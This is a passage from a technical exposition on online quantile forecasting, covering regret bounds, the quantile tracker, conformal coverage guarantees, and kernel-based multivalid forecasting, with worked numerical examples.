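Gradient descent can exploit the curvature if its steps shrink as 1/t instead of staying near 1/√T. *Online Quantile Regression* (Shen, Xia and Zhou, 2024) proves this for linear rules. Its algorithm takes large steps that shrink roughly geometrically while the weights are far from the true ones, then steps that shrink as 1/t once they are close. The regret is of order n log T, plus a term for the initial error that does not grow with T. The noise may have infinite variance, but the proof assumes that the features are Gaussian, that one fixed linear rule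 gives the true quantile in every round, and that the density of the noise around that quantile stays above a positive constant.

With thousands of features, even n log T is large. If only a few features matter, an algorithm can set all but the largest weights to zero. Doing this after every step can exclude useful features, because a weight that starts at zero has only one small step to become one of the largest before the next reset. Zhou and Lin (2026), in *Adaptive Iterative Hard Thresholding for Online High-dimensional Quantile Regression*, therefore zero out the smaller weights rarely at first and more often later. In simulations with 2,000 features, 20 of which mattered, this gave much smaller errors in the weights than ordinary gradient descent.

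Their logarithmic regret bound applies only to the average loss over a sliding window of recent rounds, not to each round's own loss. It also starts only after an initial period, by the end of which the algorithm must have found all the relevant features.

Both results assume random data and do not cover an adversary. Fast rates are still possible with some dependence between rounds. *Stochastic Online Convex Optimization*, a 2021 paper on probabilistic time series forecasting, derives them from curvature of the expected loss, even for non-stationary series, but only for regret against a fixed rule. Without such curvature, regret can again grow like √T, as in the two-point example.

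### Quantiles that drift

A forecaster can have low regret over a whole year but high regret over six months of it. Suppose that q = 0.9 and outcomes are 10 throughout the first half of the year and 90 throughout the second. The best constant for the year is 90, so someone who always forecasts 90 has no regret over the year. In the first half, though, that forecast loses 8 per round, while a forecast of 10 would have lost nothing.

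Regret on every time interval is a stricter standard. It is the forecaster's largest regret over any run of k consecutive rounds, measured against the best constant for that run. For one chosen k, gradient descent with the fixed step size η = D/(max(q, 1 − q)√k) keeps this regret to at most D · max(q, 1 − q) · √k. The earlier proof gives this bound from any starting round, because the forecast is always within D of the comparison constant.

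The difficulty is that each length needs its own step size, as the bounds for D = 100 and q = 0.9 show:

| Step size set for | Rise after an outcome above | Fall after an outcome at or below | Bound per round, any 400 rounds | Bound per round, all 10,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 rounds | 5.0 | 0.56 | 4.5 | 2.3 |
| 10,000 rounds | 1.0 | 0.11 | 11.7 | 0.9 |

When the outcomes jump from 10 to 90, the forecast catches up in 16 rounds with the larger steps and 80 with the smaller ones. When they drop from 90 to 10, it takes 144 and 720 rounds. Forecasts of high quantiles fall slowly because most outcomes are expected to lie below them.

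Bhatnagar and colleagues remove the choice by running many copies of gradient descent. A new copy starts in every round and runs for a time proportional to the largest power of two that divides the round number, so the copy from round 12 runs for half as long as the one from round 8. Only about log T copies are active at any time, and the forecast is their weighted average, with more weight on copies that have performed well. The regret over any k consecutive rounds is at most 15D√(k(log T + 1)), for all k simultaneously.

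The rate is nearly optimal, but the constant is so large that the bound is trivial for short runs. At q = 0.9, the loss is at most 0.9D per round. With T = 10,000, the bound is below this maximum only for runs longer than about 2,800 rounds.

In tests, regret was much lower than the proved bound. The researchers took forecasts of 5,111 time series, most of them from the M4 forecasting competition, and tracked the 0.9-quantile of the size of the forecast errors. On the daily series, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, they measured the worst regret over any 20 rounds. With the forecasting model Prophet, this worst regret averaged 0.005 for the combined method, 0.008 for a single copy of gradient descent and 0.051 for the plain quantile of past errors. The bound for these tests is about nine times the largest possible loss, so it cannot explain the low regret. Most of the improvement over the plain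 quantile came from gradient descent rather than from combining copies.

Liu and colleagues object that the method requires a known upper limit on the errors, which forecasters often lack. Interval regret has nevertheless become a practical measure of forecast performance. *Optimization-based Online Conformal Prediction for Multi-step Forecasting* (2025) uses it, with runs of 15 rounds, to assess forecasts of flu hospitalizations, weather and electricity. Interval regret concerns loss, however, and *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage* (2026) notes that it does not directly guarantee coverage.

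If the data are random between changes, a forecaster can do better by detecting each change and restarting. Zhou and Lin compare the average subgradients in two neighbouring windows and restart when they differ by too much. Each stable period adds a start-up loss and a term of order log T to the regret, and each change adds the loss incurred before detection. This works only if the changes are large enough to detect and far enough apart for the algorithm to recover. The interval guarantee applies to any sequence, including a slow drift, which meets neither condition.

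### When outcomes react to the forecast

All these bounds still hold when outcomes react to forecasts, as in the financial markets and recommendation systems that Voitovych and colleagues mention. But regret can then be badly misleading, because it scores every rule on the outcomes that occurred.

Suppose that when the forecast is at least 50 hospital admissions, people stay at home and 20 patients arrive. When the forecast is below 50, people carry on as usual and 90 arrive. A forecaster who runs gradient descent at q = 0.9 lowers the forecast gradually until it falls below 50, then sees 90 admissions and raises it sharply. The forecast settles near 50 and is above it in nine rounds out of ten. The loss is about 3 in those rounds and 36 in the others, for an average of 6.3.

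By the usual measure, the regret is close to zero, because nine outcomes in ten were 20, the rest were 90, and every constant forecast between 20 and 90 loses 6.3 on average on those outcomes. But forecasting 50 every time would have led to 20 admissions and a loss of 3 in every round. There would also have been 70 fewer admissions in every tenth round, a benefit that the pinball loss does not count.

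Forecasts can also be self-fulfilling. Suppose a forecast of fuel demand above 50 sets off panic buying, which spreads demand evenly between 0 and 100, while a lower forecast keeps it evenly spread between 0 and 20. Someone who always forecasts 90 loses 4.5 per round and has almost no regret, because regret compares forecasts on the same outcomes, where a forecast of 18 would have lost about 30 per round. But publishing 18 would have prevented the panic buying and reduced the loss to 0.9 per round.

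No algorithm can guarantee low regret against what other forecasts would have caused unless something limits how outcomes react to forecasts. An adversary could secretly pick one half of the range before the first round. If the first forecast falls in that half, every later outcome equals that forecast. Otherwise, every later outcome follows the two-point distribution. The forecaster has an even chance of choosing the wrong half and cannot undo the mistake, while a constant forecast in the right half would have lost nothing after the first round. If outcomes depend only on the current forecast, and always in the same way, the forecaster can recover from the mistake by trying different forecasts and learning how much each one loses.

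## Does low regret mean that outcomes fall below the forecast as often as stated?

No, a forecaster can have low regret even though every outcome lands above the forecast. Suppose the outcome is 0.5 in every round and the forecast in round t is 0.5 − 1/t. The forecast is always too low, so coverage is zero, however small the gap between forecast and outcome. But pinball loss shrinks with that gap and is only q/t in round t. The best constant forecast, 0.5, has no loss, so the regret is q(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/T), which grows like q ln T. At q = 0.9, it is about 8.8 after 10,000 rounds.

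Regret can also stay low when the forecast is always too high. Liu and colleagues recount an example from a 2025 paper by Angelopoulos, Jordan and Tibshirani, in which the forecast in round t exceeds a constant outcome by 1/√t. Coverage is then 100%, while the regret after T rounds is at most 2(1 − q)√T, or 20 after 10,000 rounds at q = 0.9.

The outcome never changes in these examples, but Ramalingam and colleagues give one where it does. The outcome alternates between 0.5 and 1, the forecast alternates with it between 0.4 and 0.9, and q = 0.5. Coverage is again zero. The forecaster loses 0.05 per round, while the best constant forecast loses 0.125, so the regret over 10,000 rounds is −750. Spreading each outcome evenly over a range of width 0.1 around its usual value changes none of these figures.

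Here the forecaster has negative regret even though its forecasts are always too low, because they follow the changes in the outcome, which no constant forecast can do. The same can happen with random data. If a coin toss decides which kind of round comes next, and a feature reveals the result, the same forecasts still have negative regret and zero coverage. A richer comparison class would reveal the problem. A rule that forecasts 0.5 or 1 according to the feature has zero loss, so the forecaster's regret against that rule is 0.05 per round.

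Accurate coverage does not guarantee low regret either. Perdomo and Recht describe a forecaster who names the top of the range whenever coverage so far is at or below q, and the bottom otherwise. If an outcome at or below the forecast is a hit and any other outcome is a miss, naming the top guarantees a hit and raises the running total of hits minus q per round by 1 − q, while naming the bottom guarantees a miss and lowers the total by q. The total starts at zero, rises only when it is at or below zero, and falls only when it is above zero, so it stays within max(q, 1 − q) of zero. After T rounds, the coverage error is therefore at most max(q, 1 − q)/T, or 0.9 percentage points after 100 rounds at q = 0.9. Perdomo and Recht point out that the procedure merely approximates the number q by averaging zeros and ones. If outcomes are spread evenly between 0 and 100, its average loss at q = 0.9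 is 9 per round, twice that of a constant forecast of 90.

### The quantile tracker

Gradient descent on the pinball loss gives both low regret and correct coverage, but the two guarantees have separate proofs. Angelopoulos, Candès and Tibshirani named this method the quantile tracker in *Conformal PID Control for Time Series Prediction* (2023). The forecast rises by ηq when the outcome exceeds it and falls by η(1 − q) otherwise.

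They developed it for conformal prediction, a family of methods that use the size of any model's past errors to put a range around its forecasts. Here, y_t is the size of the model's latest error and p_t is the half-width of the range, so a hit means the range contained the true value.

Suppose outcomes lie between 0 and R, and so does the first forecast. The forecast never gets more than one step outside the range, because the next outcome must be a miss if the forecast is below 0 and a hit if it is R or more. Adding up the updates over T rounds leaves only the first and last forecasts:

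Σ (1{y_t ≤ p_t} − q) = (p_1 − p_{T+1})/η.

The left side is T times coverage minus q, and the two forecasts on the right are at most R + η apart. Hence

coverage error ≤ (R + η)/(ηT).

For R = 50 and η = 5, the bound is 11/T, or 11 percentage points after 100 rounds and 1.1 after 1,000. The proof uses only the outcomes' range, so the bound holds even if the adversary sees each forecast before choosing the outcome.

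The coverage guarantee requires that forecasts be allowed to leave the range of outcomes. Suppose every outcome is 0, as with daily deaths in a small county, and q = 0.9. If a forecaster resets negative forecasts to 0, every round eventually becomes a hit and coverage tends to 100%. The tracker with η = 5 instead falls to −0.5, misses, jumps to 4, and returns to −0.5 after nine hits. Its coverage is exactly 90% only because it predicts a negative number of deaths every tenth day.

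The coverage bound also shrinks as the steps get bigger, so a small bound doesn't guarantee a useful forecast. With η = 50, the bound is 0.2 points after 1,000 rounds, but the forecast rises by 45 after every miss and falls by 5 after every hit. Liu and colleagues note that a tracker with very large steps jumps above the whole range after a miss and stays there until it falls below zero, much like Perdomo and Recht's forecaster. The step size with the best regret bound for 1,000 rounds is about 1.8, which gives a coverage bound of 2.9 points.

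*Error-quantified Conformal Inference for Time Series* (2025) reports that the tracker's step is usually a multiple of the gap between the largest and smallest recent errors. The forecaster then doesn't have to guess the scale of the data, but the updates no longer cancel as neatly and the bound above doesn't apply as it stands. The full method of Angelopoulos and colleagues also includes an integrator, which adds a correction that depends on the total coverage error so far, and a scorecaster, a separate model that predicts the next error from trends and seasonal patterns.

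The tracker developed from adaptive conformal inference, which Gibbs and Candès introduced in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (2021). That method adjusts a level rather than the forecast, raising the level after a miss and lowering it after a hit. The forecast is the quantile of past errors at the current level. Since levels run from 0 to 1, the same proof applies with R = 1. However, the level can leave that interval. With q = 0.9 and a step of 0.05, three misses in a row take the level from 0.9 to 1.035, and the method must then report an infinite range to be sure of a hit. The tracker avoids this because each update moves its forecast by only a limited amount.

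### When low regret is enough

With independent outcomes from one distribution and no features, low regret does imply correct coverage. Near the true quantile p*, where the outcome has density f, a forecast p has an excess expected loss of about f·(p − p*)²/2, and its chance of a hit is about f·|p − p*| away from q. The square of that gap is therefore 2f times the excess loss. Averaging over rounds gives

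average coverage gap ≤ √(2f × regret/T),

with expected regret on the right. Ramalingam and colleagues prove a bound of this form that holds with high probability.

The square root makes the bound weak. For outcomes spread evenly between 0 and 100, f is 0.01. After 10,000 rounds at q = 0.9, gradient descent's worst-case regret is 1,520, which limits the average gap to 5.5 percentage points. The plain quantile of past outcomes, whose total excess loss was about 44, has a gap of at most 0.9 points. The argument fails once the forecaster uses features, because the forecast and outcome can then vary together, as in the alternating example.

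Swap regret deals with that problem by measuring regret separately for each forecast value. In the alternating example, a constant forecast of 0.5 would have had zero loss in the rounds where the forecast was 0.4, and a constant forecast of 1 would have had zero loss in the rest. The swap regret is therefore 0.05 per round, even though the ordinary regret is negative. Ramalingam and colleagues prove that swap regret is low if and only if coverage is close to q at every forecast value. Perdomo and Recht's forecaster fails this standard because its coverage is 100% when it forecasts the top of the range and 0% when it forecasts the bottom.

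Both directions of the theorem require that, within each group of rounds, no short interval contains too many or too few outcomes. The forecasts must also come from a finite grid. The forecast 0.5 − 1/t shows why. It never repeats a value and the outcome never changes, so its swap regret is still only 8.8, and its coverage is still zero. Even when the conditions hold, the theorem allows a coverage error that depends on the grid and on how concentrated the outcomes are, and that doesn't disappear with more rounds.

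Angelopoulos, Jordan and Tibshirani studied gradients instead of regret. A sequence of forecasts is in gradient equilibrium if the average gradient of the loss tends to zero. For the pinball loss, this means correct coverage. For squared error, it means that forecasts are neither too high nor too low on average. Gradient descent with a fixed step η and no constraints on the forecasts achieves gradient equilibrium for any loss, provided the forecasts don't grow as fast as T, because the gradients add up to (p_1 − p_{T+1})/η. Neither low regret nor gradient equilibrium implies the other, since the forecast 0.5 − 1/t has only low regret and Perdomo and Recht's forecaster has only gradient equilibrium.

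### Linearised regret

Liu and colleagues found a stricter kind of regret that does imply coverage, for any algorithm. With g_t = 1{y_t ≤ p_t} − q, the linearised regret against a constant u is

Σ g_t(p_t − u).

Linearised regret replaces each round's pinball loss with the straight line that touches it at the forecast. The line lies on or below the true loss, so linearised regret is never smaller than ordinary regret. When a forecast is too low, the line keeps falling past the outcome, whereas the true loss starts to rise. If every forecast is slightly too low, a constant that is far too high therefore has a very low linearised loss. For example, the forecast 0.5 − 1/t has linearised regret of more than qT against the constant u = 1.5, although 1.5 would have been a worse forecast.

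Suppose an algorithm's linearised regret against u is at most B(u) for every number u, and outcomes lie between 0 and R. A miss means that the forecast was below the outcome, so −g_t p_t is at most q·y_t. After a hit, the forecast is at least as high as the outcome, so −g_t p_t is at most zero. Putting this into the regret bound gives

−u Σ g_t ≤ B(u) + qRT.

Now choose u of size U, with the opposite sign to Σ g_t. The left side becomes U times the absolute value of the sum, so

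coverage error ≤ B(U)/(UT) + qR/U.

Both terms go to zero as T grows if U can increase slowly with T while B(U) still grows more slowly than T. For gradient descent with R = 50, η = 5 and q = 0.9, the best choice of U gives a bound of 13.7 percentage points after 1,000 rounds. Adding up the updates gave 1.1 points, so this argument is looser, but it also covers other algorithms.

One of those is the researchers' own method, which needs neither a step size nor a known range. It treats the forecast p_t as the stake of a gambler who starts with $1 and bets that the next outcome will be a miss. The gambler wins q·p_t after a miss and loses (1 − q)p_t after a hit, which is a fair bet if misses have probability 1 − q. A miss means that p_t was below y_t, so each win is less than q·y_t and the gambler's wealth never exceeds 1 + q Σ y_t. But with a betting strategy called the universal portfolio,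 wealth would grow exponentially if the share of misses stayed away from 1 − q. Wealth can't grow that fast, so the share of misses must approach 1 − q.

The resulting bound barely depends on the size of the outcomes. After 1,000 rounds at q = 0.9, it is 6.6 percentage points if outcomes stay below 50 and 7.8 if they stay below 5,000. The tracker with a step of 5 has a guarantee of 1.1 points in the first case but no guarantee in the second.

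Liu and colleagues tested the method on ten years of American Express share prices, using Prophet's forecasts and a target of 95%. They gave the gradient descent method an advantage by choosing its step size in hindsight from the same data.

| Method | Coverage | Average width of range | Longest run of misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal portfolio | 93.2% | 14.8 | 4 days |
| Earlier betting method | 92.0% | 16.9 | 15 days |
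| Adaptive conformal inference, self-tuning | 95.6% | infinite | 6 days |
| Gradient descent, tuned afterwards | 94.8% | 16.4 | 3 days |

The self-tuning version of adaptive conformal inference met the target by giving an infinite range on at least a tenth of days. The universal portfolio's ranges were narrower than those of gradient descent partly because they missed more often. They missed 6.8% of outcomes, over a third more than the 5% target.

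### What strict coverage costs

Even if a forecaster knows the true 0.9-quantile of independent outcomes, the number of outcomes that fall below the forecast in 10,000 rounds will typically differ from 9,000 by about 30, just by chance. A method that guarantees a smaller error must sometimes depart from the best forecast to correct for this chance variation.

*The cost of enforcing long-run coverage*, by Gui, Barber and Ma, studies how much a coverage guarantee harms forecasts when the outcomes are independent draws from one distribution. The guarantee requires the coverage error after T rounds to be at most κT^{−β}, for every T and every sequence of outcomes, where κ is a constant. The paper measures the harm as the expected number of rounds in which the outcome is a hit for the forecaster but a miss for someone who knows the true quantile, or the reverse. For quantile forecasts, this equals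 the sum over rounds of the gap between the true probability of a hit and q.

The smallest possible regret is provably of order √T for β up to 1/2, and of order T^β beyond that. Learning the quantile from data leads to regret of order √T even with no coverage requirement. Up to β = 1/2, requiring strict coverage therefore increases the smallest possible regret by at most a constant factor.

The change comes at β = 1/2 because the limit on the error in the number of hits, about T^{1−β}, is then similar in size to chance variation. At β = 0.3, the limit is 631 hits after 10,000 rounds, which chance variation almost never reaches. At β = 0.7, it is 16 hits, and chance variation reaches it repeatedly. A random total confined to a band of width W spends roughly 1/W of its time at the edges, so the forecaster has to force a hit or a miss in about T/W rounds, which is T^β when W = T^{1−β}.

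The table gives these orders of magnitude for 10,000 rounds, with all constants set to 1. The last column is for the quantile tracker with steps that shrink as t^{−(1−β)}, which has the same kind of coverage limit.

| β | Allowed coverage error | Smallest possible cost | Cost of the tracker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 6.3 points | 100 rounds | 398 rounds |
| 0.5 | 1 point | 100 rounds | 1,000 rounds |
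| 0.7 | 0.16 points | 631 rounds | 2,512 rounds |
| 0.9 | 0.025 points | 3,981 rounds | 6,310 rounds |

The tracker has a higher loss because every outcome moves its forecast, even when the forecast was already right. The forecast fluctuates around the true quantile by about the square root of the step size, and the total added loss is of order T^{(1+β)/2}. With a fixed step, the fluctuations never shrink, so the added loss grows in proportion to T.

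Gui and colleagues reach the smallest possible order with a simple method. The forecaster normally uses the ordinary quantile of past outcomes. If a miss would break the coverage limit, it forecasts the top of the range instead, and if a hit would break the limit, it forecasts the bottom. All 500 simulated runs of 250,000 rounds each stayed within the limit, and at β = 0.3 the forced forecasts added almost nothing to the loss.

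This method works very well when the data are stable. But if outcomes suddenly rise, the quantile of past outcomes stays too low for a long time. The forecaster soon reaches the limit and must forecast the top of the range in most rounds, as Perdomo and Recht's forecaster does. Coverage is still correct, but the forecasts are useless when people need them most. Gui and colleagues leave open the question of how to keep forecasts informative when the data drift.

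Liang, Ren and Chen (2026) study drift in *Optimal training-conditional regret for online conformal prediction* using the same sum of coverage gaps, which they call training-conditional regret. The sum uses the size of each round's gap, so a forecast that is too high one month doesn't offset one that is too low the next. At q = 0.9, Perdomo and Recht's forecaster has a gap of 0.1 when it names the top of the range and 0.9 when it names the bottom. Its gap averages 0.18 per round, even though its overall coverage is almost perfect.

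Their method uses the quantile of one block of rounds as the forecast throughout the next block, and makes each block three times as long as the last. After every outcome, it checks the coverage error over every stretch of the current block that ends at the latest round. If any error is too large to be due to chance, it starts again with short blocks. When the distribution changes abruptly N times, the total gap is of order √((N + 1)T), apart from logarithmic factors. With three changes in 10,000 rounds, that is about 200, or an average gap of 2 percentage points. If the distribution drifts smoothly and K measures its total movement, the total gap is of order √T + K^{1/3}T^{2/3}. The researchers prove that no method based on past errors can improve either rate by more than logarithmic factors.

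The theorem's alarm threshold is so high that, at q = 0.9, a block that starts around round 10,000 needs more than 7,500 consecutive misses to trigger a restart. A practical version would need a much lower threshold. Unlike the tracker's coverage bound, the theory also requires outcomes, or the model's errors, to be independent from round to round. Epidemic data often violate this assumption because one week's error tends to resemble the last.

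### When outcomes are only partly observed

A shop that sells out doesn't learn how many more customers would have come. The tracker can still update, because it needs only whether the outcome was a hit or a miss. Methods that compare many candidate forecasts need more information to score each one.

Yang, Kim and Park (2026), in *Online Conformal Prediction with Adversarial Semi-Bandit Feedback via Regret Minimization*, choose among K candidate thresholds when the forecaster sees the outcome only if it falls inside the predicted range. After a miss, the forecaster still knows that every narrower range would have missed too. Over T rounds, their bound on the shortfall in coverage is a term of order √(K ln K/T) plus a remainder. The first term is large. With the 200 candidates and 50,000 rounds of their image-recognition test, it is about 0.15 before constants, as large as the target share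 of misses. The remainder is a more serious problem because part of it is defined as the actual share of misses minus the target share, which is the quantity the theorem is supposed to bound. The evidence that the remainder shrinks comes from experiments, in which the share of misses approached the target or stayed below it.

*Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (Skalse, Pona and colleagues, 2026) considers a harder case, in which the forecaster must choose in each round between making a forecast and asking for the outcome. An automated safety monitor might face this choice if it can pass difficult cases to a human but gets no feedback on the cases it decides itself. The paper's forecaster asks at random in a fraction T^{−1/3} of the T rounds, which is 10% for 1,000 rounds and 1% for a million.

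They get coverage from ordinary regret by changing the forecaster's reward. A hit earns between q and 1, with more for a narrower range, while a miss or a question earns nothing. The widest possible range always earns exactly q, so the best fixed threshold earns at least q per round, and a forecaster with low regret earns nearly that much. Only hits earn a reward, and none earns more than 1, so the share of hits is at least the average reward. The expected regret is of order T^{2/3}, so expected coverage is at least q minus a term of order T^{−1/3}. This is only a lower limit, and coverage in their experiments was sometimes above the target, with wider ranges as a result. The guarantee also requires the adversary to fix the whole sequence of outcomes before the first round.

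## Can a quantile forecast hold its stated rate in every chosen subgroup?

A forecaster can keep coverage close to q in every subgroup chosen in advance, if each contains enough rounds. Correct overall coverage does not ensure this. A hospital's 0.9-quantile forecast that is high enough on every weekday but on only 65% of weekend days still has 90% coverage overall. Gupta, Jung and colleagues (2021), in *Online Multivalid Learning*, point out that a method with 95% coverage can miss every outcome in a group that makes up less than 5% of the population.

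Running a separate quantile tracker for each subgroup works if the subgroups don't overlap. But a rainy Saturday in flu season belongs to at least three subgroups, and three trackers would usually give three different forecasts. Overlapping subgroups need a single forecast that corrects the errors of all of them together, which defensive forecasting can produce.

### Cancelling past errors

The simplest case has outcomes of 0 or 1 and forecasts between 0 and 1. Suppose the only aim is for the forecasts to have the same average as the outcomes. Let E be the total of the past errors y − p. After the next round, the square of the new total is

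(E + y − p)² = E² + 2E(y − p) + (y − p)².

The last term is at most 1. The forecaster must choose p before seeing y, but can still keep the middle term from being positive. If E is positive, a forecast of 1 ensures that y − p is at most zero. Otherwise, a forecast of 0 ensures that y − p is at least zero. E² therefore grows by at most 1 per round, and |E| is at most √T after T rounds.

Perdomo and Recht show that if this method's first forecast is 0, every later forecast repeats the previous outcome. The errors then cancel, leaving a total equal to the latest outcome, so the average error is at most 1/T and the forecaster passes the test without learning anything about the future.

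The method is more useful when its forecasts must pass harder tests, each defined by a function f_j of the features and the forecast. For example, one function might equal 1 at weekends and 0 otherwise. For quantiles, the error is g = 1{y ≤ p} − q, which is 1 − q when the outcome y is at or below the forecast p and −q when it is above. For each test, the forecaster keeps a running total V_j of g × f_j over the past rounds. The weekend total equals the number of weekend days times the difference between weekend coverage and q, so weekend coverage is good when the total is close to zero relative to the number of weekend days.

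After the next round, the sum of all the squared totals is

Σ V_j² + 2g Σ V_j f_j(x, p) + g² Σ f_j(x, p)².

The middle term should again be at most zero. If Σ V_j f_j(x, p) is positive, there have been too many hits in rounds like this one, so the forecaster should aim for a miss. If the sum is negative, it should aim for a hit.

### Kernels

Written out in full, the sum Σ V_j f_j(x, p) takes each past round's error g_s and multiplies it by

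k((x, p), (x_s, p_s)) = Σ f_j(x, p) f_j(x_s, p_s).

The only information the forecaster needs about the tests is a kernel k, which is a function of two rounds. For a list of subgroups, k is the number of listed subgroups that contain both rounds. The list can be infinite, provided there is a formula for k.

A kernel's function space contains the weighted combinations f = Σ w_j f_j of its tests. The norm ‖f‖ is the smallest square root of Σ w_j² among all weights that produce f. Each test on the original list therefore has a norm of at most 1.

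Perdomo and Recht describe a kernel, originally derived by Vovk, for numbers u and u′ between 0 and 1. These could be the shares of a hospital's beds that are occupied on two days:

k(u, u′) = ½ min(u, u′)² + ½ min(1 − u, 1 − u′)² + 5/6.

The kernel equals 4/3 if both shares are 0 or both are 1, and 5/6 if one is 0 and the other is 1. Days with similar occupancy thus count for more. In the kernel's function space, the squared norm is

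‖f‖² = (∫ f(u) du)² + ∫ f′(u)² du,

so steep functions have large norms. Consider a tent-shaped test that equals 1 at 50% occupancy and falls in a straight line to 0 at 40% and 60%. Its slope is 10 in size over an interval of length 0.2, which contributes 20 to the squared norm, and the norm is about 4.5. A tent one tenth as wide has a norm of about 14. Since the error bounds are proportional to the norm, they are weaker for narrow ranges of occupancy.

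Adding two kernels gives a kernel whose function space contains the tests of both, so one algorithm can handle subgroups and occupancy together.

### The Quantile Any Kernel algorithm

Dwork and colleagues turned this idea into an algorithm for quantiles. Outcomes lie between known limits Y_min and Y_max. In round t, the algorithm uses a running error function, which depends on the forecast p that it is considering:

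S_t(p) = Σ_{s<t} g_s k((x_t, p), (x_s, p_s)) + ½(1 − 2q) k((x_t, p), (x_t, p)).

The sum is the one from the middle term above, and the last part sharpens the bound. The algorithm then takes these steps:

1. Calculate S_t at both ends of the range.
2. If neither value is negative, forecast Y_min, which makes a miss all but certain.
3. If neither value is positive, forecast Y_max, which guarantees a hit.
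4. If the values have opposite signs, keep halving the range to find two points, p_1 and p_2, at which S_t still has opposite signs. Stop when they are at most 1/(10Bt³) apart, where B is the largest value of k between a round and itself.
5. Forecast p_1 with probability |S_t(p_2)| / (|S_t(p_1)| + |S_t(p_2)|), and p_2 otherwise. These probabilities make the average of S_t zero.

If none of the tests depends on the forecast, S_t has the same value at every p, and the algorithm always forecasts one of the two ends of the range. Coverage would be correct in every subgroup, but the forecasts would be useless. Perdomo and Recht therefore include the forecast itself among the tests. A forecaster who only uses the ends of the range fails this test, because all the hits come with high forecasts and all the misses with low ones.

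As an example, suppose that daily admissions range from 0 to 100, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and q = 0.9. The listed subgroups are "all days" and "weekends". The kernel is the number of subgroups that two days share, plus the product pp′ of their forecasts. Today is a Saturday, and the forecaster has already made 100 forecasts:

- There were 89 hits in 100 days, so the total for all days is 89 − 90 = −1.
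- There were 25 hits in 28 weekend days, so the weekend total is 25 − 25.2 = −0.2.
- The past forecasts add up to 60, of which 58 comes from days with hits, so the total for the forecast test is 58 − 0.9 × 60 = 4.

Today belongs to both subgroups, so k((x_t, p), (x_t, p)) = 2 + p² and

S_t(p) = −1 − 0.2 + 4p − 0.4(2 + p²) = −2 + 4p − 0.4p².

S_t is −2 at the bottom of the range and 1.6 at the top. The 11 misses came with low forecasts, averaging 18 patients, so a low forecast today would resemble forecasts that missed too often, and a high one would resemble forecasts that hit too often. The search tries 0.5, where S_t is −0.1, then 0.75, where it is 0.78, and so on. After 25 halvings, it has two points near 0.528, about three millionths of a patient apart, and the forecast is 52.8 admissions.

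The random choice hardly matters here because S_t is continuous, but it matters when a test changes abruptly with the forecast, such as a test for whether the forecast is at least 60. If S_t jumps from −2 just below 60 to 1 just above it, the algorithm picks the lower point with probability 1/3 and the higher with probability 2/3.

### The bound and its proof

Suppose that outcomes come from Lipschitz distributions, so that no interval of length h has probability above ρh. Dwork and colleagues prove that, for every function f in the kernel's function space,

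|Σ E[g_t f(x_t, p_t)]| ≤ ‖f‖ · √(ρ + q(1 − q) Σ E[k_t]),

where k_t is the kernel between round t's own input and itself, and E is the average over the random forecasts and outcomes. If k_t never exceeds B, the right side is at most ‖f‖√(ρ + q(1 − q)BT). This is the guarantee of indistinguishability: for each test, the average product with the errors shrinks as 1/√T.

The proof follows the sum of squared totals, which is written ‖V_t‖² below. Since g_t takes only the values 1 − q and −q, its square equals q(1 − q) + (1 − 2q)g_t. Putting this into the formula for the new sum of squares gives

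‖V_t‖² = ‖V_{t−1}‖² + 2g_t S_t(p_t) + q(1 − q)k_t.

Dwork and colleagues include the extra part of S_t because it absorbs the term with 1 − 2q. The remaining step is to show that g_t S_t(p_t) is almost never positive on average.

If the algorithm forecasts Y_min, S_t is at least zero and g_t is −q. If it forecasts Y_max, S_t is at most zero and g_t is 1 − q. The product is at most zero in both cases. For the two-point forecast, let c_1 and c_2 be the expected values of g_t at p_1 and p_2, and let τ be the probability of p_1. The expected product is

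τS_t(p_1)c_1 + (1 − τ)S_t(p_2)c_2 = τS_t(p_1)(c_1 − c_2),

because τS_t(p_1) + (1 − τ)S_t(p_2) = 0. The difference between c_1 and c_2 is the probability that the outcome lands between the two points, which is at most ρ/(10Bt³). Since S_t adds up t terms of size at most B, it is at most tB in size. The expected product is therefore at most ρ/(10t²).

Doubling this and adding it up over all rounds gives less than ρ, however large T is, so the expected value of ‖V_T‖² is at most ρ + q(1 − q)ΣE[k_t]. For a combination f = Σ w_j f_j, the sum Σ g_t f(x_t, p_t) equals Σ w_j V_j, which is at most ‖f‖ · ‖V_T‖ by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. Taking averages completes the proof. The argument limits the typical size of the errors for all tests at once, so large errors in opposite directions can't cancel out.

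The factor q(1 − q) makes the bound smaller for extreme quantiles. Its square root is 0.22 at q = 0.95, compared with 0.5 at the median. Perdomo and Recht's simpler version of the algorithm leaves out the extra part of S_t, and their bound lacks this factor. At q = 0.95, their bound is therefore 4.6 times as large if ρ is small.

### What the limit on ρ rules out

An adversary who could place outcomes exactly would defeat the two-point forecast. Suppose S_t is negative at p_1 and positive at a slightly higher p_2, and the adversary puts the outcome between them. A forecast of p_1 then misses when a hit was needed, and a forecast of p_2 hits when a miss was needed, so the accumulated error grows in either case. With a limit on ρ, the adversary has almost no chance of placing the outcome in such a narrow gap.

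The limit can be very loose. Outcomes spread evenly over an interval of width w, on a range from 0 to 1, have ρ = 1/w. With q = 0.9 and k_t = 1 in every round, the other term under the square root is 900 after 10,000 rounds. If the outcomes in a round were spread evenly over just a hundredth of the range, ρ would be 100 and the bound would rise only from 30 to 31.6. The algorithm doesn't take ρ as an input.

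Counts such as admissions or deaths don't meet the condition. Gupta and colleagues suggest adding a little random noise to the outcomes and then widening the forecasts by the noise's maximum size. For admissions, the noise could be spread evenly between −½ and ½, and the published forecast would be half a patient higher than the algorithm's. The published forecast then covers the true counts at least as often as the algorithm's forecast covers the noisy ones. It may cover them much more often, as in a county with no deaths on most days.

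### Regret from the same guarantee

The theorem of Dwork and colleagues concerns test functions, but a bound on pinball regret follows from it in a few lines. As in the proof for gradient descent, the convexity of the pinball loss gives

Regret against h ≤ Σ g_t(p_t − h(x_t)).

The right side is the sum that the theorem bounds, with the test function f(x, p) = p − h(x). If the kernel's function space contains f, the expected regret is at most ‖f‖√(ρ + q(1 − q)ΣE[k_t]). For linear rules h(x) = w·x, the function space of the kernel pp′ + x·x′ contains f, and the norm of f is at most √(1 + ‖w‖²).

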